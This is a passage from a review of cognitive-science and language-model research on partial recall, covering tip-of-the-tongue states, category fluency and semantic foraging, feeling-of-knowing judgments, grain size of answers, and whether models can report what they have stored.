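"Isolationism" is a doctrine about foreign relations, like "unilateralism", so Qwen2.5-72B gave an answer in the right category. But the definition began with "the belief that countries should", which already supplied the category. Xia and colleagues did not measure how often wrong answers belonged to the same category as the right one. Even a high rate would be weak evidence about memory as long as the definition reveals the category. The standard experiments on people have the same problem.

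Sok and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers were of the right kind, and found that most answers given after a wrong cue were. They report no such figure for the errors that models made unaided. Following earlier work, Ruscio and Thompson describe factual errors as fluent answers of the correct type, and their main experiments assume this. Neither of the two hypotheses that Cárdenas Piepereit tested concerned the kind of name a model gave by mistake.

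Calderon and colleagues came closest to measuring how often a model has the category without the specific answer. Their grading scheme had a separate label for answers that were correct at a different level of detail, as "France" would be if the question called for "Lyon". Because it's hard to say how much credit such answers deserve, they left them out of the scores, along with answers they could not grade. The two groups together made up less than 5% of all responses. Models may rarely have only the category, or they may just rarely give it as an answer, since the prompts asked for a short answer and a wrong city would satisfy that request.

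A wrong answer of the right kind is weak evidence of partial recall. In the experiments by Saynova and colleagues, models that were guessing also gave answers of the right kind, because the question itself shows what kind of answer is needed. A proper test would need a category that the question leaves out, such as the country of a person's birthplace. It could use Calderon and colleagues' method to sort the facts a model gets wrong into stored and unstored ones. If the model's wrong cities were in the right country more often for stored facts than for unstored ones, and the people's names didn't reveal the country, that would show the model had recalled part of the answer without the rest.

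### How far this resembles the human state

Language models, like people in a tip-of-the-tongue state, can fail to produce a word and then pick it out of a list. Both do better when given the beginning of the word or more time to work on it. Xia and colleagues claim only that these outcomes are similar, and they avoid the term "tip of the tongue" for what they found in models.

In English, the models recognized 89% of the words they had failed to name. Xia and colleagues compare this with a 2016 study by Norman and colleagues, in which people who could not recall the answer to a general-knowledge question picked it from four options only 33.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The two tests used different questions, and a definition probably makes the right option easier to work out, so the gap may reflect the materials more than memory.

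A more important difference is that a model that fails to name a word often has a weaker grasp of its meaning too, whereas people in a typical tip-of-the-tongue state know what the word means and lack only its sound. Xia and colleagues asked all six models to define the words, and an automatic judge checked the definitions from four of them. It accepted 78% to 96% of the definitions for words the models could name, 39% to 81% for words they recognized but could not name, and 15% to 47% for words they did not recognize.

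This makes it doubtful that the two kinds of failure have the same cause. Theories of speech assume that people retrieve a word's form as a unit in a separate stage, but nobody has shown that language models do. The comparison of outcomes is also incomplete, because Xia and colleagues did not test people on the same definitions. They call such a test the decisive missing control.

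## Listing members of a category

In most recall tests, people have to retrieve one particular item. In the category fluency task, they are given a category and list its members, for example by naming as many animals as they can in three minutes. Because they are told the category, the task doesn't show how people retrieve it. But they aren't given subcategories such as pets, farm animals or sea creatures, so the task may show whether people use these to find "hamster", "cow" and "shark".

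### Slowing down, clusters and switches

People list fewer and fewer new items as time goes on. Bousfield and Sedgewick, in *An Analysis of Sequences of Restricted Associative Responses* (1944), found that the number of items listed by time $t$ roughly follows the curve

$$n(t) = N\,(1 - e^{-kt}),$$

where $N$ is the number the person would eventually list and $k$ sets the speed. On this curve, people find the same share of the remaining items in every minute. Someone with 50 animals to find who gets 40% of them in the first minute would list 20 animals, then 12, then 7.

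This slowing does not require subcategories. If someone drew at random from a bag of 50 animal names, put each one back and called out only the new ones, the total number called out would level off in almost the same way.

The order of the items is better evidence. Gruenewald and Lockhead (1980), among others, found that people tend to produce similar items together. In *Clustering and Switching as Two Components of Verbal Fluency* (1997), Troyer, Moscovitch and Winocur proposed two processes: clustering, in which people list members of one subcategory, and switching, in which they move to another. They sorted animals into 22 overlapping subcategories. Many later studies count a switch whenever an animal shares no subcategory with the one before it, as in this invented list:

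| Animal | Subcategory shared with the previous animal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cat | – | first cluster begins |
| dog | pets | same cluster |
| wolf | canines | same cluster |
| fox | canines | same cluster |
| horse | none | switch |
| cow | farm animals | same cluster |
| sheep | farm animals | same cluster |
| shark | none | switch |
| whale | water animals | same cluster |

The list contains three clusters, with two switches in eight steps. "Cat" (a pet) and "fox" (a canine) are in the same cluster because "dog" is both a pet and a canine. A person could produce this cluster by going from each animal to a similar one, without thinking of "pets" or "canines".

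### Searching memory like a foraging animal

Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, compared people listing animals with a bird feeding on berries. The longer the bird stays at one bush, the harder it is to find another berry there, but flying to a new bush takes time. A result from ecology, the marginal value theorem, gives the best time to leave. If the bird spends time $t_W$ at each bush and $t_B$ traveling between bushes, and finds $g(t_W)$ berries per bush, its average rate is

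$$R = \frac{g(t_W)}{t_W + t_B}.$$

To maximize $R$, the bird should leave when its rate of finding berries at the current bush falls to the best average rate it can achieve overall.

For example, suppose a person takes 6 seconds to find the first animal of a new cluster, then 2, 3 and 6 seconds to find the next three:

| Animals listed before leaving | Total time | Animals per minute |
|---|---|---|
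| 1 | 6 s | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8 s | 15.0 |
| 3 | 11 s | 16.4 |
| 4 | 17 s | 14.1 |

This person should leave after three animals, when the average time per animal is 3.7 seconds. The third animal took less time than that, but the fourth would take more.

Hills and colleagues tested this on 141 students, who typed an average of 36.8 animals in three minutes. The first animal after a switch to a new cluster took longer than a student's average pause, and the second took less time than average. Pauses then grew toward the average as students ran out of animals in the cluster. Students listed about five fewer animals for each second of difference between their last pause before a switch and their own average pause.

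For 132 of the 141 students, the last pause before a switch did not differ significantly from their average. That fits the theorem, but each student produced only one list, with few switches, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

Hills and colleagues also built a model that chooses the next animal using two cues: how common its name is and how similar its meaning is to that of the previous animal. At a switch, the model drops the similarity cue. After "hamster", for instance, it might produce "horse" because the word is common. This model fitted 85 students better than one that used both cues throughout. When they defined a switch as a dip in similarity instead of a change of subcategory, the switching model fitted 131 students better.

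The comparison gave the switching model an advantage because the researchers had located the switches in the students' own lists, so the model included information about when the next animal would be unlike the last one. When it switches, the model retrieves an animal such as "horse" by word frequency, without first retrieving a subcategory such as "farm animals".

### A random walk that looks like foraging

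People might produce the same pattern without deciding when to leave a cluster. In *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) simulated a random walk on a network of 5,018 words. The links came from an experiment in which people responded to a word such as "bed" with words it brought to mind, such as "pillow". The walk began at "animal" and repeatedly followed a random link. Whenever it reached a new animal, the simulation added that animal to its list.

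The number of steps between new animals represented the pause between them. If the walk went from "dog" to "cat", back to "dog" and then to "mouse", the pause before "mouse" was two steps. Four versions of the walk took more steps than average to reach the first animal of a new cluster and fewer than average to reach the second. Walks whose last pause before a switch was further from their own average pause also found fewer animals, as Hills and colleagues had observed in people.

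The walk followed no strategy. Animals of the same kind have many links to one another and few to other animals, so the walk tends to stay among them, revisiting some, until it happens to take a link out. A simpler version used only cluster membership, usually moving to a random animal in the same cluster and occasionally to one outside it, and it produced the same pattern.

Jones, Hills and Todd, in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, objected that the network was built from word associations that were already the product of retrieval. They argued that saying "cat" in response to "dog" requires a retrieval process very similar to saying "cat" after "dog" in a list of animals. They compared the network to a famous chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. Their own model used similarities learned from Wikipedia, and a random walk over those similarities did not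 reproduce the human pauses.

That objection is good, but it does not rule out a random walk. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) found that a random walk could also reproduce the human pattern on networks built from ordinary text. The result therefore depends on how the network organizes words, not only on whether it includes people's associations.

### What later studies add

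The two accounts differ in what a switch is. If people forage, they control when they switch, and switching should depend on different mental processes from clustering. In a random walk, staying and switching are the same process, and switches take longer only because few links lead out of a cluster. But both accounts predict long pauses at switches, and Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024) note in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* that existing models of the two kinds gave identical results when predicting where people switch.

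Better timing data have not settled the matter either. Zemla, Gooding and Austerweil (2023), in *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood*, analyzed three lists from each of 527 people aged 25 to 69. Across the whole group, people spent an average of 6.99 seconds in a cluster, close to the optimal time of 6.89 seconds under the marginal value theorem. The theorem gives the best time to switch clusters but, as Zemla and colleagues point out, does not specify which mental process produces the switch.

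Some evidence suggests that switching between clusters is a separate process. Zemla and colleagues cite research in which people with damage to the frontal lobes, which help control deliberate behavior, switched less often, but they also cite work that casts doubt on whether such control matters only for switching. In a 2023 study by Lundin and colleagues, activity in the hippocampus and part of the cerebellum increased at switches and built up while people stayed in a cluster. A controlled search would explain this pattern, but so might a single process that becomes harder as familiar animals run out.

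*Foraging in Semantic Fields* (Hills, Todd and Jones, 2015), a later study by the foraging researchers, is more informative about whether subcategories come first. It compared a search that uses predefined subcategories with a search in which each animal leads to a similar animal. The second, which uses no category information, best explained most people's lists. People took no longer to move between predefined subcategories than to make other steps at the same point in a list, but they did take longer to move away from a run of similar animals. People can therefore produce what looks like a run of farm animals without first retrieving "farm animals".

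### How language models' lists compare with people's

Language models also list similar animals together. Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, compared 681 lists from people with 2,285 from four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters). Each model continued from the first animal on a person's list. The models tended to move between the same subcategories as people (correlation 0.70), but they switched subcategories less often, at 40% of steps compared with 55%.

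People also produced more varied lists of animals than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026). The researchers used a separate model to represent the animals as vectors and measured the distances between them. The lists from 82 people had larger distances between consecutive animals and covered a wider range of animals than the lists from any of the three models, even though the researchers had told the models to play people with 30 different occupations.

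They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens. At some temperatures a model matched people on one measure, but no setting produced a match on all three. The third measure, how unpredictable the size of each step was, is hard to interpret because it classified steps as large or small relative to the median of the same list. That puts about half the steps in each group however varied the list is.

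Models' lists also lack variety when the category is a first letter instead of a meaning. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on listing words that begin with a given letter, and none reproduced the range of differences among 106 people. This is not very surprising, because each person has a different memory, while repeated lists from one model all come from the same stored knowledge.

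Models may stay in clusters longer than people do because staying doesn't slow them down. A person who has named the obvious pets can take many seconds to think of another, but a model runs one pass per token whether or not the next animal is similar to the last. Leaving a cluster at the right moment therefore saves the model no time, so the marginal value theorem gives no grounds for expecting it to switch. If a model's list looks like foraging, that is probably because the model learned from human text and represents similar animals in similar ways.

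### Raising all the answers, then removing the old ones

When a model lists several answers, it also has to avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B do this. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analyzed only the cases where all three answers were correct. They used the logit lens to see which answers the attention and MLP parts of each layer made more or less likely.

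Suppose the model has listed Beijing and Shanghai and is about to add Guangzhou. In the middle layers, attention brings information about China to the last token. MLPs then raise the scores of all three cities, including the two already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to "Beijing" and "Shanghai" lowers their scores, and the MLPs strengthen the effect, which leaves Guangzhou with the highest score. The model repeats this process for every new answer.

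The relation heads in Pythia-2.8b also raise many answers together, but here the MLPs did so, and the cities they raised were in the right country. Yan and Jia tracked only the three cities that the model would eventually list, so their evidence does not show that it raises every city it knows. The evidence also does not show whether the model first represents "Chinese city" as a category, because the request already contains both "cities" and "China".

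The earlier answers also help the model find new ones. When Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to the first answer, the MLPs promoted the second and third answers less. So "Beijing" both lowers its own chance of appearing again and makes "Shanghai" more likely. This resembles how one animal leads to another when people list animals, and it does not require a subcategory.

### What happens inside a model when it switches

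In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) looked for something like foraging inside five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model listed animals 100 times. The researchers applied the J-lens to four of the models and counted how many animals from the current subcategory were among the 25 highest-ranked words but not yet on the list. As that number fell, the model became more likely to switch to another subcategory.

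The model's supply of similar animals therefore predicts when it will switch subcategories, as in foraging. But the number of animals left in the subcategory also falls as the list grows, and a researcher can count those without looking inside the model. In Gemma-2-9B, the lens predicted switches better than this count in most layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, it did so only in the last fifth of the layers, and in Qwen2.5-7B there was no reliable difference between the two.

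Words for subcategories also appeared in the lens. For instance, "water" tended to rise more than words for unrelated subcategories before a model switched to sea animals. This is the closest the fluency studies come to showing a category before an item, but the rise was small. In both Gemma models, the difference between the right subcategory word and the unrelated ones was more than ten times as large at the new animal as just before it. The model had already produced the animal by then, so most of the signal for "water" may come from having written "shark" rather than from a step toward finding it.

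An intervention gives better evidence that subcategories can guide which animal a model lists next. When Leckie and colleagues added the J-lens direction for a subcategory word while Gemma-2-9B was listing other animals, the next animal came from that subcategory in up to 45% of cases. Adding the average direction of the subcategory's members worked in up to 68% of cases. In most models, the subcategory word was most effective in the middle or later middle layers, while the average of the members was most effective near the end. These results show that a model can use "water" to find a sea animal, but not that it normally does so when it switches subcategories by itself.

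The researchers also found a direction that changed how often a model switched, whichever subcategory came next. Adding it at one layer of Gemma-2-9B raised the share of steps that were switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. Random changes of the same size had less effect. This looks like the separate control over switching that the foraging account proposes. However, in their example of a list with few switches, the model also repeats "cow", "goat" and "pig" several times. The direction may therefore affect the model's tendency to repeat itself as well as how often it switches.

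Lacosse and colleagues found a simpler change when Llama-3.3-70B read lists of animals that people had written. When a person's next animal came from the same subcategory, the model's later layers gave the average animal in that subcategory seven times the probability of the average animal outside it. When the next animal came from a different subcategory, the two probabilities were almost equal. The main change was that the old subcategory lost its advantage, which would also happen if there were simply no closely related animals left to name.

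### Why clusters do not show that the category came first

Category names can help people recall words, as in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, but a cluster in an ordinary list of animals shows only that neighboring items are related. The researcher who scores the list adds the label "farm animals" afterwards. The person who made the list may have thought of a farm and then of animals that live there, or may have thought of a cow, which brought a sheep to mind.

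Pauses cannot distinguish these possibilities either. A long pause before "cow" could be the time it takes to choose a new subcategory or to find any animal unlike the last few. Leckie and colleagues could read both subcategory words and animal names in models before a switch, but they did not test which rose first.

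## How people judge and report what they cannot recall

When people list animals, they report only what they have retrieved, but they can also make judgments about answers they have not retrieved. Someone who cannot name the principality between France and Spain may still be confident of recognizing the name in a list. This feeling of knowing is a simple report of partial knowledge. The person might be detecting the stored answer or inferring that they know it from what the question brings to mind, including the kind of thing the answer is.

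### Hart's procedure

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced what became the standard test of these judgments. People first try to recall the answers to a series of questions. For each answer they cannot recall, they judge whether they would recognize it among several options, and then they take the recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the judgments were relatively accurate.

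Many later studies found the same. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, also compared the judgments with how well people relearned the answers and identified them by sight. These tests are a useful check because people, like language models, can sometimes pass a recognition test by working out which option fits.

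Researchers usually score the judgments with a measure called gamma. Suppose a person fails to recall 40 answers and then judges and tries to recognize each of them (the numbers are invented):

| Judgment | Recognized | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| "I would recognize it" | 14 | 6 |
| "I would not" | 8 | 12 |

Gamma compares every recognized answer with every unrecognized one and ignores pairs that got the same judgment. In 14 × 12 = 168 pairs, the person gave the more favorable judgment to the answer they later recognized. In 6 × 8 = 48 pairs, they gave it to the other one. If $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $D$ the number in the wrong order, then

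$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = \frac{168-48}{168+48} \approx 0.56.$$

A gamma of 1 means the judgments always put the answers in the right order, and 0 means they order them no better than chance. Gamma does not detect general overconfidence. A person who estimated a 99% chance of recognizing some answers and a 90% chance for the others could have a gamma of 1 and still get half of all the answers wrong.

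Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, criticized the procedure for revealing when an answer is wrong. If a person answers "Andorra" to the question about the principality, the experimenter moves on. If the person answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognize the right answer, so the person learns that Liechtenstein is wrong. Someone who had hesitated between the two can now be sure of recognizing Andorra. In his main experiments, Koriat therefore asked for a judgment whether or not people had recalled the answer.

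### What the judgment could rest on

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor with direct access to memory, which detects whether an item is stored even when they can't retrieve it. Koriat compares this to a computer's directory, where a user can see that a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned, and it would explain why their judgments tend to be accurate.

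A rival explanation, cue familiarity, is that people judge that they know an answer because the question seems familiar. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, asked people to say very quickly whether they knew the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to calculate it. The more often people had seen 25 + 39, the more likely they were to say that they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39. The experiment had not shown them these problems before, so they can't have been detecting an answer stored during it.

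Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar separation with pairs of words. When people had seen the first word of a pair in another task, they were more confident of recognizing the second, but no better at recalling it. When they had produced the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better, but were no more confident of recognizing the words they failed to recall. The results were less clear with general-knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to either the question or the answer raised confidence.

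Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had people learn two lists of word pairs. People were more confident about the second list when the first words of its pairs had also appeared in the first list, but repeating the second words had no such effect. However, in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) point out that repeating the first words also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. A familiar question may therefore raise confidence because it brings more to mind.

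When people search for an answer, they come across fragments such as a letter, a similar word, a broad meaning or a memory of having once known it. In his accessibility account, Koriat proposed that people judge their knowledge by how much comes to mind and how easily, regardless of whether it is correct.

An earlier version of this idea held that people judge whether they know a word by responding only to correct fragments. In *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing* (Schacter and Worling, 1985), people who could not recall a word said whether it meant something good or bad. They were more accurate about words they felt they knew. Koriat objects that they had to choose good or bad every time, so the researchers could count only correct answers as partial knowledge. The earlier version also does not explain how people can tell which of their fragments are correct.

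### Wrong letters raise confidence too

To test his account, Koriat needed to count wrong fragments as well as correct ones. He showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, the students did another task for 18 seconds and then reported as many letters as they wanted. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for the string if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then estimated their chance of recognizing the string and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

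| Letters reported | Average estimate | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

Wrong letters raised the estimates too. Koriat compared cases in which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the average estimate was higher when students had reported more wrong letters, although wrong letters tended to go with worse recognition.

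The estimates were still useful because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct, so counting letters mostly meant counting correct ones. The number of letters a student reported predicted recognition at least as well as the student's own estimates, with an average gamma of 0.58 against 0.51 for the 27 students whose data allowed the comparison. An observer with no access to the student's memory could have predicted recognition equally well by counting the reported letters.

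A system can give a useful report of its partial knowledge by inferring from cues, without inspecting its memory. An accurate report by itself is therefore not evidence of direct access to memory. To show direct access, researchers would have to find that the report contains information about the stored item that the available cues do not.

When Koriat's students reported four letters, their estimates averaged 88.6% if all four were correct and 82.0% if at least one was wrong, so they apparently had some idea of which letters to trust. Koriat suggests that this is because correct letters come to mind more easily. In a second experiment, with strings of five letters, students started to answer sooner when their letters were correct. They also gave higher estimates after quick answers than after slow ones with the same number of letters (43.1% against 38.8%). Speed is another cue that could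 explain why estimates were higher for correct letters without direct access, though the experiment does not prove that it explains the whole difference.

Koriat found the same pattern with coarse information about a word's meaning as with its letters. In a third experiment, 24 students learned translations of made-up words, as in the later study by Koriat and colleagues. When they could not recall a translation, they said whether it meant something good or bad, or declined to say. Their choices were right 67% of the time. They also estimated their chance of recognizing the translation, and these estimates averaged 50.1% after a correct choice, 47.3% after a wrong one and 34.9% when they declined. People who believe they know roughly what a word means are thus more confident that they would recognize its translation, even when they are wrong about the meaning.

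However, the estimates in this third experiment did not reliably predict recognition. Students recognized 60.6% of the words for which their estimates were above their own median and 57.3% of the others. The experiment therefore provides evidence about where confidence comes from, but it can't explain why confidence is usually accurate.

### Confidence without knowledge

If people judge by how much comes to mind, they should be confidently wrong about questions that bring mostly wrong things to mind. Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may think of Sydney, its harbor and its opera house, which would raise their confidence without helping them recognize "Canberra".

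Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this prediction with general-knowledge questions. He first had 36 students answer 95 questions, many chosen to mislead. When he asked who the first Roman emperor was, 14 students gave an answer, but none said Augustus. Only six answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original family name, and all six correctly said Zimmerman. Koriat could therefore measure how often a question drew any answer separately from how often those answers were right.

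For the next experiment, he selected 37 ordinary questions and 37 deceptive ones. About 40% of the earlier students had answered the questions in each set, but 78% of their answers were right for the ordinary questions and only 19% for the deceptive ones. He added 36 questions that hardly anyone tried to answer. Another 30 students had five seconds to estimate their chance of picking the right answer from two options, without deliberately searching for it. These are the results for questions to which they gave no answer at that stage:

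| Type of question | Average estimate | Answers recognized | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Rarely answered | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students were equally confident about ordinary and deceptive questions, though they did worse than chance on the deceptive ones. On these, they were wrong more often when they felt surer. If they had been detecting the right answers in memory, they should have been more confident about the ordinary questions.

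A defender of direct access has two replies. First, a student who had stored both "Canberra" and "Sydney" might have chosen "Sydney" anyway, because the wrong option was usually the most common wrong answer from the first experiment. Second, a monitor might have correctly detected "Sydney", the answer the student was looking for. In a later experiment with the same questions, students who chose the wrong option on a deceptive question said 54% of the time that it was the answer they had been trying to recall.

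Koriat's results are therefore strong evidence that confidence does not track the correct answer, but weaker evidence that people have no access at all to what they have stored. The experiment with letters strengthens the second claim, because students had just seen the string and knew which one they had to remember, yet wrong letters still raised their confidence. The results of the two experiments can be explained without direct access, though they don't rule out a small contribution from it.

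When they could not answer, 18 students in the later experiment also wrote down any clues that came to mind, such as letters or similar-sounding words. They wrote an average of 0.38 clues for both ordinary and deceptive questions, compared with 0.17 for questions that people rarely answered. This fits Koriat's assumption that questions which draw many answers also bring more fragments to mind when recall fails. The clues were more often correct for ordinary questions than for deceptive ones.

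### A familiar question or many possible answers

A familiar question usually brings more to mind, so these results do not separate accessibility from cue familiarity. Koriat and Levy-Sadot separated the two by varying how familiar the subject of a question was and how many possible answers people could think of. In one set of four questions, they asked who choreographed and who composed "Swan Lake" and "The Legend of Joseph". "Swan Lake" is the more familiar ballet, and most people can name more composers than choreographers.

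In a preliminary study, people given 40 seconds per category listed an average of about seven members of the larger categories, such as composers, and two of the smaller ones. Another 40 students then tried to answer the questions and estimated their chance of recognizing each answer among four options. Their estimates averaged 49% for questions about familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. Estimates were also higher for larger categories (45%) than for smaller ones (38%), but category size had a substantial effect only when the subject was familiar.

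Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that people use both cues. If the question seems unfamiliar, they hardly search and soon decide they don't know. If it seems familiar, they start to search, and the possible answers they find raise their confidence further. In a follow-up experiment, the effect of category size again depended on familiarity when people made their judgments after a delay, but not when they made them immediately. This supports the idea that familiarity acts first.

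The effect of category size is strange if people are reasoning carefully, because having more composers to choose from should make it harder to find the right one. But someone who thinks of several composers may feel close to the answer even if none of them is right. Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe an earlier experiment that asked Israeli participants which American state Yale University is in. 42% gave an answer, naming nine different states between them, and all of them were wrong. Those who gave no answer estimated their chance of recognizing the right state at 45%, but only 8% of them did. Another group, asked about the College of William and Mary, gave no answers and rightly felt that they didn't know, although they presumably knew the names of just as many states.

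The Yale question also shows how category information can mislead people about what they know. People knew from the question that the answer was an American state. Being able to name some states made the answer feel accessible, though it gave them no information about where Yale is.

There are two reasons for caution about the effect of category size. People in the preliminary study recalled somewhat more correct answers for the larger categories, so what they knew might explain part of the difference in confidence. And Schreiber and Nelson (1998) found the opposite effect with word lists, where people were less confident when a cue was associated with more of the words they had learned. Competition between possible answers may therefore lower confidence in some tasks and raise it in others.

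### Choosing how specific to be

Besides judging whether they would recognize an answer, people with partial knowledge can give a less specific one. Someone who is not sure that an event happened in 1863 may say "in the 1860s". Psychologists call the level of detail in an answer its grain size. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe choosing a grain size as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarser answer is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information.

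Suppose a quiz asks when the first line of the London Underground opened. A contestant thinks there is a 30% chance that it was in 1863 and a 90% chance that it was in the 1860s. More specific answers earn more points, but any wrong answer costs five:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Points if right | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | 30% | 10 | −0.5 |
| The 1860s | 90% | 4 | 3.1 |
| The 19th century | 99% | 1 | 0.9 |
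| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

The contestant should say "the 1860s", even though 1863 is correct. More generally, let $p_f$ be the probability that the fine answer is right and $p_c$ the probability that the coarse one is. If they earn $v_f$ and $v_c$ points and a wrong answer costs $L$, the fine answer is better when

$$\frac{p_f}{p_c} > \frac{v_c+L}{v_f+L}.$$

Since 1863 is in the 1860s, the left side is the probability of 1863 given that the decade is right. For this contestant it is 33%, and the threshold on the right side is 9/15, or 60%. The threshold falls to 40% if wrong answers lose no points and rises to 80% if they lose 20. The coarse answer is therefore best when someone is sure of the decade but has little idea of the year, especially if wrong answers lose many points.

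People can choose a sensible grain size without doing this calculation. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) proposed that people give the most specific answer they feel sure enough about. A contestant who wants to be at least 80% sure would also say "the 1860s" under this rule. Goldsmith and colleagues found that people do adjust how specific their answers are to stay accurate. This ability should become more useful as memories fade because, as Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) note in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, people often remember the gist of an event after they have lost the details.

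Later work showed that this rule was too simple. Suppose another contestant is only 40% sure of the decade but 95% sure of the century. The rule would have them say "the 19th century", which is probably right but not very informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave more specific answers than their confidence justified, even though they were free to be as vague as they liked. They seem to want an answer to be informative as well as probably right. When they can't give an answer that is both, they can say "don't know" if the experimenter allows it.

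A specific but wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a person was overconfident. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author make this argument about guesses in general. A person asked who will win a party's nomination may name one candidate because that is more informative than naming two, while knowing that naming two is more likely to be right. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that researchers should judge estimates partly by how useful they are to the people who receive them.

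A coarse answer is just as ambiguous about what someone has retrieved. The contestant who said "the 1860s" had thought of 1863 and chosen not to say it. Someone who says that a person was born in "a French city" may also have thought of Lyon and not trusted it, or may have retrieved nothing more specific. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask for the coarse answer, then for a best guess at the specific one, and check whether the guesses were right more often than they would be if people knew only the category.

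## When language models can report their partial knowledge

Suppose someone asks a language model where a little-known chemist was born, and it replies, "I know it was a French city, but not which one." If the reply is accurate, the model has some information about the birthplace but can't produce the city's name. However, models learn from text in which people often say such things, so a model could write this sentence even if neither of these things were true.

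The reply is a genuine report only if the model retains the category when it fails to recall the city. That information must also reach the processing that determines what the model says about itself, and it must cause the reply, so that a model with different information, or none, would have replied differently.

Models may sometimes retain a category such as "French city", but nobody has shown this directly. A model that was trained on no text about the chemist could also answer that the city is French, just because her name is Dubois.

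### Asking models about words they failed to produce

Xia and colleagues tested whether models can also report which words they would recognize after failing to produce them. A model could respond to a definition with the word itself, with "TOT" to report that it knew the word but could not retrieve it, or with "DK" to report that it did not know the word. If these reports reflected what the model had stored, "TOT" should have been more common for words that it picked out in the recognition test than for words it missed.

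The researchers asked once in a new conversation, where the model saw only the definition. It might have settled on a wrong word, such as "isolationism", and so had no basis for reporting that "unilateralism" was missing. They therefore also asked right after telling the model that its answer was wrong. Like Hart's procedure with people, this reveals the failure, but it does so equally for words the model would recognize and words it would not.

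An odds ratio measures how the model's reports of a tip-of-the-tongue state relate to its recognition of words. It divides the odds that the model recognizes a word when it reports the state by the odds when it does not. A ratio of 1 means the report is uninformative. Directly after a wrong answer, the ratio was 1.06. If the model recognized 11 out of 12 words (91.7%) when it did not report the state, a ratio of 1.06 would mean it recognized 92.1% when it did. The plausible range for the ratio was 0.75 to 1.50, and even 1.50 would raise the share only to 94.3%.

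In new conversations, the ratio was 0.90, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 1.09. This figure leaves out the many models that reported a tip-of-the-tongue state for almost all or almost none of their failures. Among 14 models, Mistral-7B reported the state for 1,468 of the 1,503 English words and Gemma-3-27B for only four, though the number of words that models recognized but could not produce varied much less. Reports also depended on how the model was asked. Llama-3.1-70B reported the state only ten times in new conversations in English, but when asked directly after a wrong answer, it did so for 78% of the words it recognized but failed to produce.

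However, this test may underestimate how well the models can report what they have stored. When given the first letter, they recalled about half of the English words they had failed to recognize, so they had apparently stored many of these words too. A model that accurately reported which words it had stored would then report a tip-of-the-tongue state for both recognized and unrecognized words, and the odds ratio would be close to 1. The experiment shows that the reports do not predict recognition, but it is weaker evidence that they are unrelated to what the model has stored.

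In *Judgments of Learning Distinguish Humans from Large Language Models in Predicting Memory*, Huff and Ulakçı (2025) compared how well people and GPT models predict human memory for sentences. People's judgments predicted what they later remembered, and the models' judgments were less accurate. The models were judging people's memory, so the study doesn't test whether a model can judge its own knowledge.

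### Detecting a failure

To report "but not which one", a model needs only a signal that it can't produce the answer, not a signal of whether it would recognize it. Xia and colleagues compared several signals that might separate the words a model could produce from those it could not, and scored each by its AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. If there are no ties, gamma, the usual measure for people's feeling of knowing, equals 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a gamma of 0.5.

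The table gives the range of results for four models in two languages:

| Signal | What it requires | AUC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among the model's sampled answers | 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability the model assigns to its answer being correct | one answer | 0.72–0.84 |
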